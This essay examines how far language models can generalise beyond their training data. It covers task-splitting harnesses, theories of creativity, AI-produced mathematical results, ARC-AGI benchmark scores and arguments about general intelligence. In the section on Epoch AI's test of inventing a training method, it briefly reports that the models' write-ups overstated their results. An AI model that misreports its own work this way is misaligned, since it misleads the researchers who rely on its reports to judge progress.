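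In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) propose that benchmarks often underestimate models because people use the models badly. Their hypothesis is that current models can already solve most of the pieces of much harder tasks, and that the next large improvement will come from models that learn to split tasks and manage their own calls, rather than from further scaling. In their main example, after training only on finding one item in 32,000 tokens, a model with four billion parameters went from nearly 0% to 100% at finding eight items in a million tokens.

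The rerun shows that 38.7% underestimated what GPT-5.2 could do with tools. But 65.6% is probably a little too high, because Claude Code wrote the tips after reading attempts at the same problems. The large gains in chess and logic also came partly from conventional solvers that the model could write in Python, as LongCoT's developers had pointed out.

The prediction about the next leap is less convincing. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Subramani's chains of facts, where each model had to answer in a single word, so better management of calls can't explain the difference.

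### Someone has to find the split

The essay on mismanaged geniuses accepts that splitting a task must itself be familiar to the model. In these experiments, the model often had help with the splitting. Claude Code wrote the tips for LongCoT-mini, and Opus 5.5 worked out the programs behind RLM-27B's training.

Without such help, the harness can make a model perform worse. On the eight harder benchmarks, the untrained Qwen3-30B averaged 22.6% alone and 15.3% in the RLM harness. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested the harness with two other open models on the labelling and counting benchmark. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's initial 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers but hadn't put them in the required format.

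Both models always got a simple search right by themselves, but the harness lowered their accuracy to 85% and 90% and raised DeepSeek's average time from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. When Wang let the sub-calls make their own sub-calls, accuracy fell further in three of the four cases and didn't improve in the other. Each figure comes from only 20 problems.

Developers who have tested the harness also report very different gains. *minRLM* (Lumelsky, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini scored 69.7% with the original version and 69.5% without it, while Lumelsky's own version raised GPT-5.2's score by 30 percentage points. Harvey, a legal AI company, reports that the harness raised the average pass rate of seven models on reviews of company documents from 23.3% to 62.4%. The benefit seems to depend on the model, the task and the details of the harness.

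### Tasks that resist splitting

Some tasks are hard to split because the answer depends on how the pieces relate. Suppose the task is to find every pair of contradictory statements in a list of 10,000. If the list is split into slices, two contradictory statements will usually end up in different ones, and there are about 50 million pairs to compare. A good program would first group the statements by topic, but it would miss any contradiction between statements in different groups. RLM-27B scored 39.8% on a benchmark that includes this kind of task, compared with 90.1% on one where it mainly had to find a short puzzle in a long text.

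*LongCoT* argues that splitting a text is different from splitting a problem, and that harnesses like the RLM struggle when later steps depend on several earlier ones. Zhang and Khattab reply, correctly, that code can describe any such pattern of dependence, and the improvement from the tips supports them. But an undetected error in one sub-call still spoils the later ones that depend on it.

Splitting a task also can't help if one of the pieces is unfamiliar. In the mazes that defeated Astra and Opus 5.5, the difficulty was working out what the switch and the gate did, and a shorter prompt wouldn't have included that information. When a problem needs a new approach, the model may have to invent the way to split it.

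### Do tools count towards a model's reach?

When the RLM labels 6,374 questions, it is debatable whether the model or the surrounding program generalises. Training hardly changed the accuracy of the sub-calls' labels on the long lists (about 82% before and 84% after), so the model mostly learned to write a better program. The neural network never had to process a list that long, because Python repeated the loop without error. But the network did have to recognise that the old plan suited the new task, and an untrained model in the same harness usually did much worse.

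Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers by hand is in a similar position. She doesn't have to hold the whole calculation in mind, because she writes the partial results on paper. People still say that she can multiply large numbers, because she chose and carried out the steps. If she uses a calculator, she gets credit only for knowing what to multiply. If a teacher gives her a worksheet with a box for each partial result, the teacher deserves some of the credit, at least until she can do the multiplication without the worksheet.

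A language model uses a stored file or a chain of thought much as a person uses paper, and Python as a person uses a calculator. The tips for LongCoT-mini were like a worksheet. Sub-calls, in which a model hands parts of the work to copies of itself, have no close human equivalent, since a person can't divide a task among 321 copies of herself.

Tools should count in a test of what people can use a model for, but not in a test of what the network can work out by itself. When tools do count, it makes sense to include general ones that the model decides how to use, and to report separately any help that someone designed for the particular task. By that standard, GPT-5.2's own score on LongCoT-mini with tools was 50.6%, and it scored 15 points more with Claude Code's help. RLM-27B's 58.5% is also its own score, because it applies its plans without a worksheet, but it had practised those kinds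 of task.

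## Whether recombination can produce new ideas

Splitting a problem into parts helps only if the ideas needed for each part already exist. Some famous discoveries seem to have needed an idea that nobody had yet, such as the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. If such ideas are really long chains of familiar steps, a model that recombines well enough could find them. If they are not, recombination alone cannot produce them.

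### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways of producing a new idea:

- *Combinational* creativity connects familiar ideas. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and Shakespeare described sleep as someone mending a sleeve.
- *Exploratory* creativity searches a conceptual space, meaning everything that some set of rules allows. A composer who writes a new piece in an established style is exploring.
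- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that weren't before. If every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Kekulé proposed that it is one, which opened up a new area of chemistry.

Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds for computers, because no program had the store of associations that people use to tell interesting combinations from pointless ones. Language models have since acquired such a store from their training text, and the debate is now about transformational creativity.

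Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, argues that transforming a conceptual space is also a form of exploration, because the space's rules can be written down and changing them means searching among possible sets of rules. Kekulé's change was a small edit, from "string" to "string or ring". Boden replies that transformation, unlike exploration, changes the starting rules. But she accepts that the boundary isn't clear-cut, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before.

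Wiggins also separates the rules of a space from the technique used to search it. A beginner and an expert organist may know the same rules of Bach's harmony, but only the expert can harmonise a melody at sight. By this standard, every proof from accepted axioms is exploration, however surprising, because the axioms already allowed it.

So transformation reduces, in principle, to a search, but the search may be too large to carry out. Suppose a new theory is ten edits away from the old one, and there are 20 options for each edit. That makes about 10 trillion sequences. Someone who can pick out the three most promising options each time has to try only 59,049. But picking them out is difficult, because a half-changed theory may look worse than the one it will eventually replace.

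*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference between exploration and transformation as one of degree. The limit on a search can be a hard rule or only a bias. Bias seems the better description of a language model, which can write any text but assigns a tiny probability to most unusual texts.

### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Could an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity? Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, answers that current language models could not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

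1. There are three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new rule or cause to explain something surprising.
2. Induction couldn't have produced general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce.
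3. Deduction couldn't have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones. The most important was the equivalence principle, which holds that the local effects of gravity are the same as those of acceleration.
4. Einstein reached this principle by abduction, using an imagined physical experience. Someone falling off a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects "fall" to the floor.
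5. Language models manipulate the words of physics without any such experience, so they can't make this jump.

Zahavy concedes that a model could notice that two theories conflict, and could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. His proposed remedy is to let AI experiment in a simulated physical world, but he limits this to the physical sciences. Mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

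Most of the replies dispute the claim that abduction needs physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units, an idea he reached through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation. Balani and Panda also say that no data pointed him to this idea. That is doubtful, because he had fitted a formula to new measurements before he looked for a derivation, but their point about physical experience still holds.

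They also report two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. The equations can therefore be reached without imagining falling observers, though Feynman already knew what he had to derive. Farmer suggests that Einstein may have recognised that two separately developed ideas, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity acts on, were the same thing. If so, the equivalence principle looks a lot like an example of Boden's combinational creativity.

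Balani and Panda still think that models can't make the jump to new ideas, but their reason is that errors never have consequences serious enough to force a model to give up a rule. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) provide some evidence against this in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. They gave 14 models incomplete tables that have an obvious completion, then added conditions that rule it out.

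In the simplest example, a hidden set sits between one input and one output, and the smallest set that meets the conditions has three elements, not the one element that seems obvious at first. The conditions require an operation that leaves the element linked to the input in place, moves another element, and undoes itself when repeated. One element therefore stays in place while the other two swap.

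Across all runs, the models gave an excluded default answer only once in 13,300 attempts. On one group of problems, three of the models gave the default in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions that excluded it, and the correct new structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. So models can abandon a default that doesn't fit the conditions. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a better theory should satisfy.

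Some AI systems have also proposed scientific hypotheses that laboratory experiments later confirmed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites one of them, Co-Scientist, as a reason Zahavy's limit is still debated. This is weaker evidence against the limit than it sounds, because a confirmed hypothesis needn't involve a new axiom. Zahavy makes a good case that fitting data and deriving consequences weren't enough for general relativity, but he doesn't show that a language model can do only those two things.

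### Byrnes's sealed data centre

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a broader argument by imagining billions of language models sealed in a data centre for thousands of years, with no human help or data. He very much doubts that they could invent language, science, technology and industry from scratch, as billions of people did over thousands of years without anyone supplying them with training data.

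New combinations don't impress Byrnes. A model can answer questions about a fluffy microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits, although nobody has described that scene before. He counts anything that a reader can understand immediately as close to the training data. Linear algebra doesn't meet that criterion, because someone who doesn't know it needs weeks to absorb the ideas.

One reply is that models can store what they discover. An agent can write its findings to a file, and developers could add them to the training data for the next model. This would be slow and expensive, but it would let knowledge build up. Mistakes could build up too, so the models would also need some way to check what they stored.

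The comparison with humanity is also unequal, because people could test their ideas on the world. People sealed in a windowless building for thousands of years wouldn't have discovered much physics either. Mathematics is a fairer test, since a proof checker can run inside the data centre. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing only against itself, although people had given it the rules, including what counts as winning.

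Byrnes's test for a real departure from the training data is also questionable. In 2016 mathematicians solved the cap-set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying in a line. The proof was short enough for specialists to follow within days, so it would probably fail his test. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers chose it as his example of the kind of new idea that models have yet to produce.

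### The mathematics of 2026

Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He discusses two of them in some detail.

In one problem, you draw some points, join every pair with a line, and give each line one of k colours. With enough points, a triangle with all three sides the same colour becomes unavoidable. The problem is to find the largest number of points for which you can still avoid one.

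With k colours, a simple scheme handles 2^k points. It splits the points into two halves, uses one colour for every line between the halves, and repeats this inside each half with the next colour. Gowers describes a better scheme, which splits the points into five groups and uses two colours for the lines between them. With ten colours, it handles 5^5 = 3,125 points instead of 1,024.

Both schemes grow exponentially with the number of colours, and many mathematicians believed that nothing could grow faster. OpenAI's model proved that the true number grows faster than exponentially. Gowers, who had worked on the problem long before, hadn't expected to see it solved in his lifetime. But he had already tried what turned out to be the right direction, so the model wasn't the first to look there.

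The other result is about groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. A group is *sofic* if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as you like. Mathematicians had published several proposals for how to build a group that isn't sofic, but nobody had found one until OpenAI's model constructed the first.

Gowers says experts are often amazed at first by the models' solutions, then decide on closer inspection that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. That describes a new combination more than a new idea, though Gowers doesn't say outright whether these two results contain a new idea.

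Other commentators take a similar view. In May, before these results, Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that the systems were mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides the advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, was easy to check but very hard to find among all the possibilities.

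Some results are harder to classify because improving a numerical result doesn't show whether the method behind it is new. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, but could not lower that number. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says the model helped lower it to 186.

It can also be unclear whose idea a result was. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct, but that doesn't show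 whether OpenAI's agents found the approach themselves or carried out one that someone else had already picked out as promising.

Gowers noticed in August that almost all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. That pattern has since weakened. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a general statement about how waves focus, and in November there was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof of a general statement can also rely on known techniques, so these results don't by themselves show that a model has had a new kind of idea.

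### Can search produce a new concept?

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, tries to describe such an idea by distinguishing searching for an object of a known kind from inventing a new kind of object. By the 1820s, mathematicians knew that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, but not why some can be solved and others can't. Évariste Galois answered this by attaching to each equation a group of rearrangements of its solutions, a concept that a longer list of solvable equations would never have led to.

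Gangloff thinks current models mainly recombine moves they have learned. He expects that more computing power would let them search known kinds of object more thoroughly, but not find new kinds. He says he could be wrong, but that he knows of no case where larger-scale search alone produced a new basic concept.

"Out of reach" seems too strong. Gangloff accepts that every definition is made from existing concepts, and a model can write any definition that a person can. The words for describing a set of rearrangements already existed in Galois's time. The obstacle is therefore that a model is unlikely to write the right definition and recognise its value. Better training or more search could make this more likely, but neither may be enough in practice. The near-zero scores of small models on OMEGA's transformative problems show how low the probability can be.

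By Gangloff's test, a new concept is usually short and leads to results that nobody could prove before, whereas a new counterexample is usually long and specific. Gowers's standard is similar. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the cap-set one, which was followed by a rush of work as people learned what the technique could do. Both tests take time to apply, and the results of 2026 are too recent to judge this way.

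### When researchers asked for a new method

Boden points out that an idea can be new to the person who has it even if someone else had it first. Researchers can therefore run a controlled test by asking a model to match a discovery it has never read about.

The research group Epoch AI did this for machine learning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. In that human-invented technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The models being tested could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

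GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

The test used only one invention, so it's a small sample. It also partly measures whether a model can get a method to work, because two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had agents work on an AI research task without internet access. Some models did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

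Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from studies that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers behind those studies judged the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model, running in a different harness, failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the evaluators had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards. But judges who have answered a question themselves may be hard on a different answer, and two questions can't support a general conclusion.

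### Why models do better at famous problems than at open research

Models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet they failed to match one machine-learning paper. The models differed, and some of the mathematics came from newer ones, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

A proof is much easier to check than a research finding. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts at a problem succeeds. If the problem is mathematical, a reliable proof checker will find the one that works. In machine learning, a useless change can appear to help because results vary from run to run. If a test wrongly passes 1% of failures, about 100 bad ideas will pass along with the good one. Repeating the experiments would remove most of them, but that takes time and money.

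Failed attempts also use fewer resources in mathematics, so models can try many more ideas. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 100 years of agent time. In Epoch AI's test, evaluating each idea required a training run. Gowers suspects that models succeed partly by trying many approaches that a person would dismiss as unlikely to work. This strategy suits mathematics better than a field where each attempt uses up part of a limited budget.

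Selective reporting makes the contrast look larger than it is. OpenAI announced the problems that its models solved, whereas Epoch AI chose one target in advance and reported the result regardless. A fair comparison would also count the mathematical problems that the models tried and failed to solve. Gowers argues that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results because they work so fast.

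People have also already done some of the work on a famous problem. They have stated it precisely, given good reasons to care about it, and often produced decades of partial results that show which approaches are promising. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide for itself what to try and whether a result is interesting.

Gowers found models weak at judging which approaches were promising, at least in August. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that seemed less promising once he had thought about them. It also kept saying that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress.

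One possible reason is that published proofs leave out dead ends, so the training data contain few examples of someone deciding which path to abandon. Another is that a model that can run a huge search has little need to learn which paths to abandon. Gowers suggests penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends, as well as rewarding them for solutions. He expects models to overcome the weakness eventually, and probably quite soon.

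## What the number of reliable steps implies for general intelligence

Gowers expects models to get better at judging which approaches are promising. Sceptics expect improvements of this kind to stop well short of general intelligence, and the evidence about steps gives them an argument:

1. General intelligence requires solving problems far from anything in one's experience.
2. We can count that distance in steps.
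3. Language models are reliable for only a few steps.
4. More training moves this boundary outwards but doesn't remove it.
5. So current models aren't generally intelligent, and more training of the same kind won't make them so.

Jeremy Howard defends nearly all of this argument. In the interview where he described models going from clever to hopeless, he said they can combine what they have read very creatively but can't go beyond it. He thinks models only pretend to be intelligent, but that this makes no practical difference where the pretence works.

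His example is a C compiler that Anthropic had Claude write in the programming language Rust, without access to any other compiler's source code. Howard says it repeats an unusual design decision from LLVM, the software underneath many compilers, which LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake. That is good evidence that Claude took this part from its training data, but it doesn't show where the rest of the compiler came from.

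### People also fail far from their experience

In a 2024 essay on whether language models can reason generally, eggsyntax gives the example of noughts and crosses in seven dimensions. The rules are simple, but hardly anyone could play it in their head without a lot of practice. We don't usually count this against human intelligence. We expect a general intelligence to handle tasks that are familiar to people, but not unfamiliar ones.

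Human discoveries also tend to come in short steps. Several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time, soon after someone has published the last idea they needed. If people could easily supply three or four missing ideas at once, this would happen less often.

The first premise is therefore too strong, because people wouldn't meet its standard either. A sceptic can reply that people complete many steps by learning along the way. Gwern similarly remarks that someone who hasn't finished a task in four hours may still finish it in 48, and that a step that goes wrong at first often becomes nearly automatic after enough repetition. Models seemed to him to stop making progress instead. Ord's later figures partly fit this, since the failure rate falls during a task for both people and AI agents, but more steeply for people.

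One explanation is that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so anything it learns during a task survives only in its context or its files. Some people think long-term memory and continued learning are the main things models lack. Others reply that a network that kept training with today's methods would still learn new concepts too slowly.

### Two meanings of "steps"

The argument also mixes the two meanings of "steps". The second premise is about distance, but much of the evidence for the third is about chain length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, failed at Tower of Hanoi by making mistakes in a method it knew, so its failure is weak evidence about how it handles novelty.

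If "steps" always means changes, most of the results on long chains are no longer relevant to the argument. The remaining evidence is harder to count because a problem's distance depends on what the model has already learned, as with seven-digit multiplication.

Some sudden failures may also come from missing context rather than distance from the training data. One reader of Howard's interview found that Claude did badly mainly when it knew too little about the project. When the reader explained the problem at length, including the dead ends and the reasons for them, Claude came close to the reader's own level or passed it. Howard's account predicts that more context wouldn't help much with a problem outside the training data, so it should be possible to test the two explanations against each other.

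### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, a definition that doesn't require counting steps. Under this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less experience and less built-in knowledge to become good at a wide range of tasks, especially tasks unlike those it has already encountered.

If two programs each win 90% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after ten million, they would score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, provided that it didn't start with more relevant knowledge. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data.

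Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to apply this definition. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and rely only on basic notions such as objects and counting. People take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2.

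ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with the number that first-time human players needed, so a program that tries everything until something works will score badly. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as those humans.

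This score applies only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts experience within the game but not the experience a player brings to it. A language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person has years of childhood play and the abilities that evolution provided. Two players who use the same number of actions may therefore have had very unequal preparation.

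### From near zero to 99.9%

Models have now almost completely solved all three tests. The table combines scores from Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI, Willison (2024, quoting Chollet on the early results) and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Earlier scores | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024), 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
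| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best entry in the 2025 competition) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% (best model, March 2026), 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The 24% came from a competition with tight hardware limits, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 95%. The change on ARC-AGI-3 was much more abrupt. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

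Astra also learned the games quickly by human standards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human data came from about 500 members of the public, and the median for each level counted only those who completed it. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. The foundation found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games.

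### How much of the score came from the harness

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

With the second harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. This suggests that Astra could usually work out a game, but scored lower with the standard harness because it lost track of what it had worked out.

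The model mattered as well. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, so tripling its score brought it to only about 40%. In the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the unpublished games.

Chollet considers such settings fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general features that any customer can use. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, seems closer to the kind he rules out. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of 95.35% on the public games with Sol and about 99% with two Claude models. Sol evidently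 had most of the necessary abilities, but Zeng and colleagues had to supply the method.

By December, two more results had made the tests less useful for separating general systems from specialised ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open model that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. It learned each game only through its context and its own files. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a small specialised model generally intelligent, but it scored higher than the 2025 winner did on a different set of puzzles.

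### How Chollet and ARC Prize read the result

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games test only a small part of this ability, because their rules never vary at random and each has a fixed goal. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet says progress has been twice as fast as he forecast, and he now expects AGI sooner.

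The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea, not only known ones. The sceptical argument is now strongest for such tasks, because the models fell far short in Epoch AI's invention test.

Astra's score is the best evidence against the third premise, because the scored games were unpublished and the player had to discover how each one worked. But Astra solved none of the mazes described earlier that contained a switch and a gate. The mazes may have given it less chance to experiment, or it may have had trouble reading the images. Either way, its ability to work out unfamiliar rules depends on the setting. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is pleased that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, which he has long said AI would need to do, but he considers it unknown how robust this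 ability is.

### A boundary that keeps moving

The fourth premise is probably true, but people have a boundary too, so the premise supports the conclusion only if models' boundary stops short of people's. Models' boundary can move a long way without disappearing, since small gains in per-step accuracy greatly lengthen the chains a model can complete, and practice at combining two skills transfers to deeper combinations.

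Eggsyntax's essay shows how quickly the evidence can change. It cited three tasks that the models of mid-2024 did badly on, which were rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling, and the ARC puzzles. Models did especially badly at the blocks when researchers disguised the problem with odd wording, such as having one object "feast" another, though eggsyntax noted that people would also struggle with some of these versions. Eggsyntax gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1. A high-compute version of o3 scored 87.5% that December. By then eggsyntax had already added that a new model, o1-preview, did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised blocks, and that this should considerably raise our confidence that language models can reason generally.

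Sceptics have a stronger case when a problem needs a step that the model never takes, because better accuracy on the other steps doesn't help and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. The near-zero scores on OMEGA's transformative problems are consistent with this, at least for small models. However, most work that we take as a sign of intelligence in people doesn't need a new method. If general intelligence required inventing one, most people wouldn't have it either, although humanity as a whole would.

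The phrase "training of the same kind" also leaves the conclusion vague. Since 2024, developers have added large-scale reinforcement learning, better harnesses and perhaps recurrent depth. If each of these counts as a new kind of training, the prediction can't fail, because any success can be attributed to the new kind. If they all count as the same kind, the prediction already looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2024.

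### When a success shouldn't count

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala lists simple tasks that leading models got wrong. He says that later success on these tasks would be no evidence of progress towards AGI, because developers could easily train a model on any of them. He is worried that everything else the models had learned didn't already carry over to such easy tasks.

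One task was a three-by-three sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. The shortest solution takes 15 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost pieces from the board, while GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

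So Claude had the skill it needed but didn't use it. This is a failure of generalisation, but practice at combining skills can reduce such failures without giving the model a new method. Another of Sotala's examples is harder to explain this way. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left an item in her jacket, hung the jacket in a closet, and later touched the item in her pocket.

Sotala is right that passing a published test is weak evidence, but fresh tests of the same difficulty avoid this problem. If models passed the old tests but kept failing simple new tasks at the same rate, that would support his view. ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games are close to such a test, and scores on them rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about five months, even in the standard harness.

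The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the tests themselves need to improve. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can explain how they reached an answer. She also recalls Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unintended cues from the people around him. Even a perfect score would not have revealed this, and investigators discovered it by changing who knew the answer.

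Mitchell and her collaborators gave language models letter puzzles with an altered alphabet and found weaknesses that had not shown up on the ordinary puzzles. Tests like this measure distance from familiar problems directly, because the researcher knows exactly what has changed.

### Where nobody can easily check the answer

Whether a task's result can be verified may predict where models fail better than the task's distance from the training data does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Marcus also expects Astra to do best where a program can check the result.

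The tasks that are easy to check aren't always the familiar ones. A new mathematical proof may be far from the training data but easy to check, while advice on running a small charity is familiar but hard to check. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, models might go further from their training data in mathematics than in everyday judgement. The results of 2026 somewhat fit this pattern. ARC-AGI-3 is also easy to check, since a level is either complete or not.

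Their view doesn't support the sceptical argument as it stands, because it attributes the weakness to a kind of task rather than to the number of steps. But it does support the first half of the conclusion, because a system that was much worse at all tasks without a clear answer would fall short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, however many steps it could manage on other tasks.

### Generality as a matter of degree

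The evidence suggests instead that generality is a matter of degree, and that the number of reliable steps is one measure of it. On this reading, where the boundary lies in each field and how fast it moves when the system gets new experience matter more than whether it exists.

Suppose system A can usually handle two unfamiliar changes to a problem in any subject. System B can handle six in mathematics but only one elsewhere. System C can handle only one in any subject, but an hour's practice makes that change familiar, so it can then handle another. At first, B does best in mathematics and A does best in every other subject. But if C keeps learning at that rate, it will pass both by the end of the day.

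A test that gives each system one attempt would rank C last, although C may well be the most intelligent by Chollet's definition. Gwern's remark about time implies that people resemble C. The leading models of 2026 look more like B, though they have some of C's ability within a single game, where they can keep notes. It isn't known how much of what they learn this way would carry over to the next game.

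A drawback of treating generality as a matter of degree is that there is no natural point at which to call a system generally intelligent. Someone who needs a threshold can use human performance, as ARC Prize does. Current models still fall short of that standard because they are weaker at open-ended work and at inventing methods. Researchers can measure these gaps, and the gaps may close, whereas the sceptical argument was meant to show that they can't.

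## How reliable models are in unfamiliar situations

The number of steps a language model can reliably take away from its training data doesn't settle how dependable it is in unfamiliar situations, though a limit of only a few steps seems to imply that people can't rely on it there. This inference is more modest than the one about general intelligence, and more useful to anyone deciding where to use a model.

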